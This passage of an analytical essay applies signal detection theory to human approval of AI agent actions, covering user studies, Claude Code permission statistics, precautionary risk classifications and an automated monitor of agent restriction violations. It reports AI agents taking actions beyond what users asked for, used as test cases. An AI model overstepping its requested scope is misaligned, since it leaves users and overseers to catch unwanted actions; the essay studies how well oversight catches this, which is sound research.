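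*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found similar behaviour in people without a software background. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on every action refused 59.6% of the excessive ones and approved 94.1% of the required ones, which gives a d′ of 1.81, a c of 0.66 and a β of 3.3. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the optimal β would have been 11/7, or about 1.6. These participants therefore needed stronger evidence to refuse an action than even an error-minimising observer would. Their criterion would have been optimal if refusing a required action were about twice as bad as allowing an excessive one.

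However, the label "excessive" is open to dispute. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 participants approved it. They may have thought it was helpful. Without that action, the refusal rate rises to 68% and β falls slightly, to 3.1.

Another group in Yan's study allows a rough test of how people respond to an alarm. For these 44 people, an AI model reviewed the actions first, let 8 through and sent them the other 10, which included all 7 excessive ones. This raised the proportion of excessive actions among those they saw from 39% to 70%. By the formula in Meyer and Kuchar, that should have lowered ln β by 1.30. If they started from the criterion of the group that decided on every action, a full adjustment would have raised the refusal rate for excessive actions from 60% to about 83%, but the actual rate was 54%.

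People who worked with the AI reviewer appeared not to adjust at all, but they were different people from those in the other group, and they may not have realised that the reviewer passed on mainly doubtful actions. Some may even have assumed that it had already removed anything harmful. The result shows at least that people don't automatically become more suspicious when a filter leaves them with a riskier set of requests.

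Neither study establishes under-adjustment in the strict sense, because neither attached penalties to the two errors, and the proportion of unsafe actions was the same, or nearly the same, within each condition. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how common violations are, because a rate of one half is much higher than most users would ever see.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

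Figures from working products usually consist of an approval rate and nothing else. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company infers that many of them approve by reflex. They may do, but the rate alone doesn't reveal their criterion. If p is the proportion of requests that are dangerous, then

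refusal rate = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

A refusal rate of 3% doesn't reveal a user's criterion, because the rate also depends on how common dangerous requests are and how well the user detects them. If 3% of requests are dangerous, a user could reach that rate by refusing exactly those requests, or by refusing at random and letting almost all the dangerous ones through. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, nearly all the refusals are false alarms, and a user with a d′ of 2 would be far more willing to refuse than they should be if they only wanted to minimise errors.

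Users of Claude Code also reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. People can reject a plan because it is clumsy or isn't what they wanted, so this rate doesn't show that they have a more lenient criterion for plans.

Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research vendor replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it, or 13.6%. The article gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so it is impossible to calculate their criterion exactly. A hit rate nevertheless sets a lower limit, since

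c = d′/2 − z(hit rate)

and z(0.136) is −1.10. If the usual assumptions hold, the testers' c was at least 1.10 whatever their sensitivity, and 2.10 if their d′ was 2.

A criterion that strict could be reasonable for someone who has approved many harmless commands in a row and has no reason to expect a dangerous one. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, as one would expect if they were learning that danger was rare. But they may also have stopped reading. A person who doesn't read a command has no evidence about it, so the criterion doesn't affect the outcome. Misses in visual search are ambiguous in the same way.

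The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment is good evidence that people let dangerous commands through, but it can't show whether they under-adjusted, because it doesn't include an optimal criterion to compare theirs with.

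### Thresholds made lenient by rule

Institutions can make it a rule to call a system dangerous on weak evidence, instead of relying on judges' willingness to do so. If missing a dangerous system is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal judge calls a system dangerous whenever the probability of danger after testing is above 1 in 1,001. A rule to treat a system as dangerous unless danger can be ruled out requires roughly this behaviour, and judges can apply it without feeling that danger is likely.

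OpenAI has made classifications of this kind. In July 2025, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user, as "High" in biological and chemical capability, though it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and in September it classified the model as Critical.

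Such a rule changes which error people make when they are unsure. Its false alarms do less harm when a "dangerous" classification leads to additional safeguards than when it means cancelling a product. But somebody still has to set a criterion for how much reassuring evidence is enough to rule a danger out, and a person who wants to release the system could set it low. A few published classifications can't reveal a developer's criterion, for the same reason that an approval rate can't reveal a user's.

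Hossain and colleagues measured the effects of a comparable rule in software. Their automated monitor can report that an action breaks the user's restriction, that it doesn't, or that the evidence is incomplete. In a test with 120 violations and 120 legitimate actions, it identified 107 of the violations and wrongly flagged 5 of the legitimate actions. It returned "unknown" for 6 violations and 2 legitimate actions. Treating every unknown as a violation almost halves the misses, raising the hit rate from 89% to 94%, and increases the false-alarm rate only from 4% to 6%.

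Blocking everything unknown interfered much more with legitimate work when the monitor could see only part of what the agent had done, reducing the proportion of legitimate tasks that the agent completed to 77%. A precautionary rule thus prevents the most legitimate work when the evidence is poor. People may be most tempted to abandon the rule then, even though an ideal judge for whom misses are very harmful would also flag far more in that situation.

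Adding a person to a good monitor may bring little benefit. Counting the unknowns as "no alarm", the monitor had a d′ of 2.97, compared with 1.26 for volunteers who saw the short description. Meyer and Kuchar give an approximation for the best sensitivity that a person and an aid can reach together:

combined d′ ≈ √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)² − 0.3 × d′(person) × d′(aid))

Here it comes to 3.05. This is a tiny gain over the monitor alone, even if the person weights its reports correctly. If the person trusted the monitor too little, the two together would do worse than the monitor alone, as happens with other aids. The two sensitivities come from different sets of cases, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

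People also tend not to commit themselves in advance when they can write the rules. A third group in Yan's study could set rules for whether the agent should spend money, send information, delete things or read private data always, never or only after asking. The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left them to judge each case and so didn't change their criterion. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions, more than either of the other groups, though some people joined this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a participant approved them when asked.
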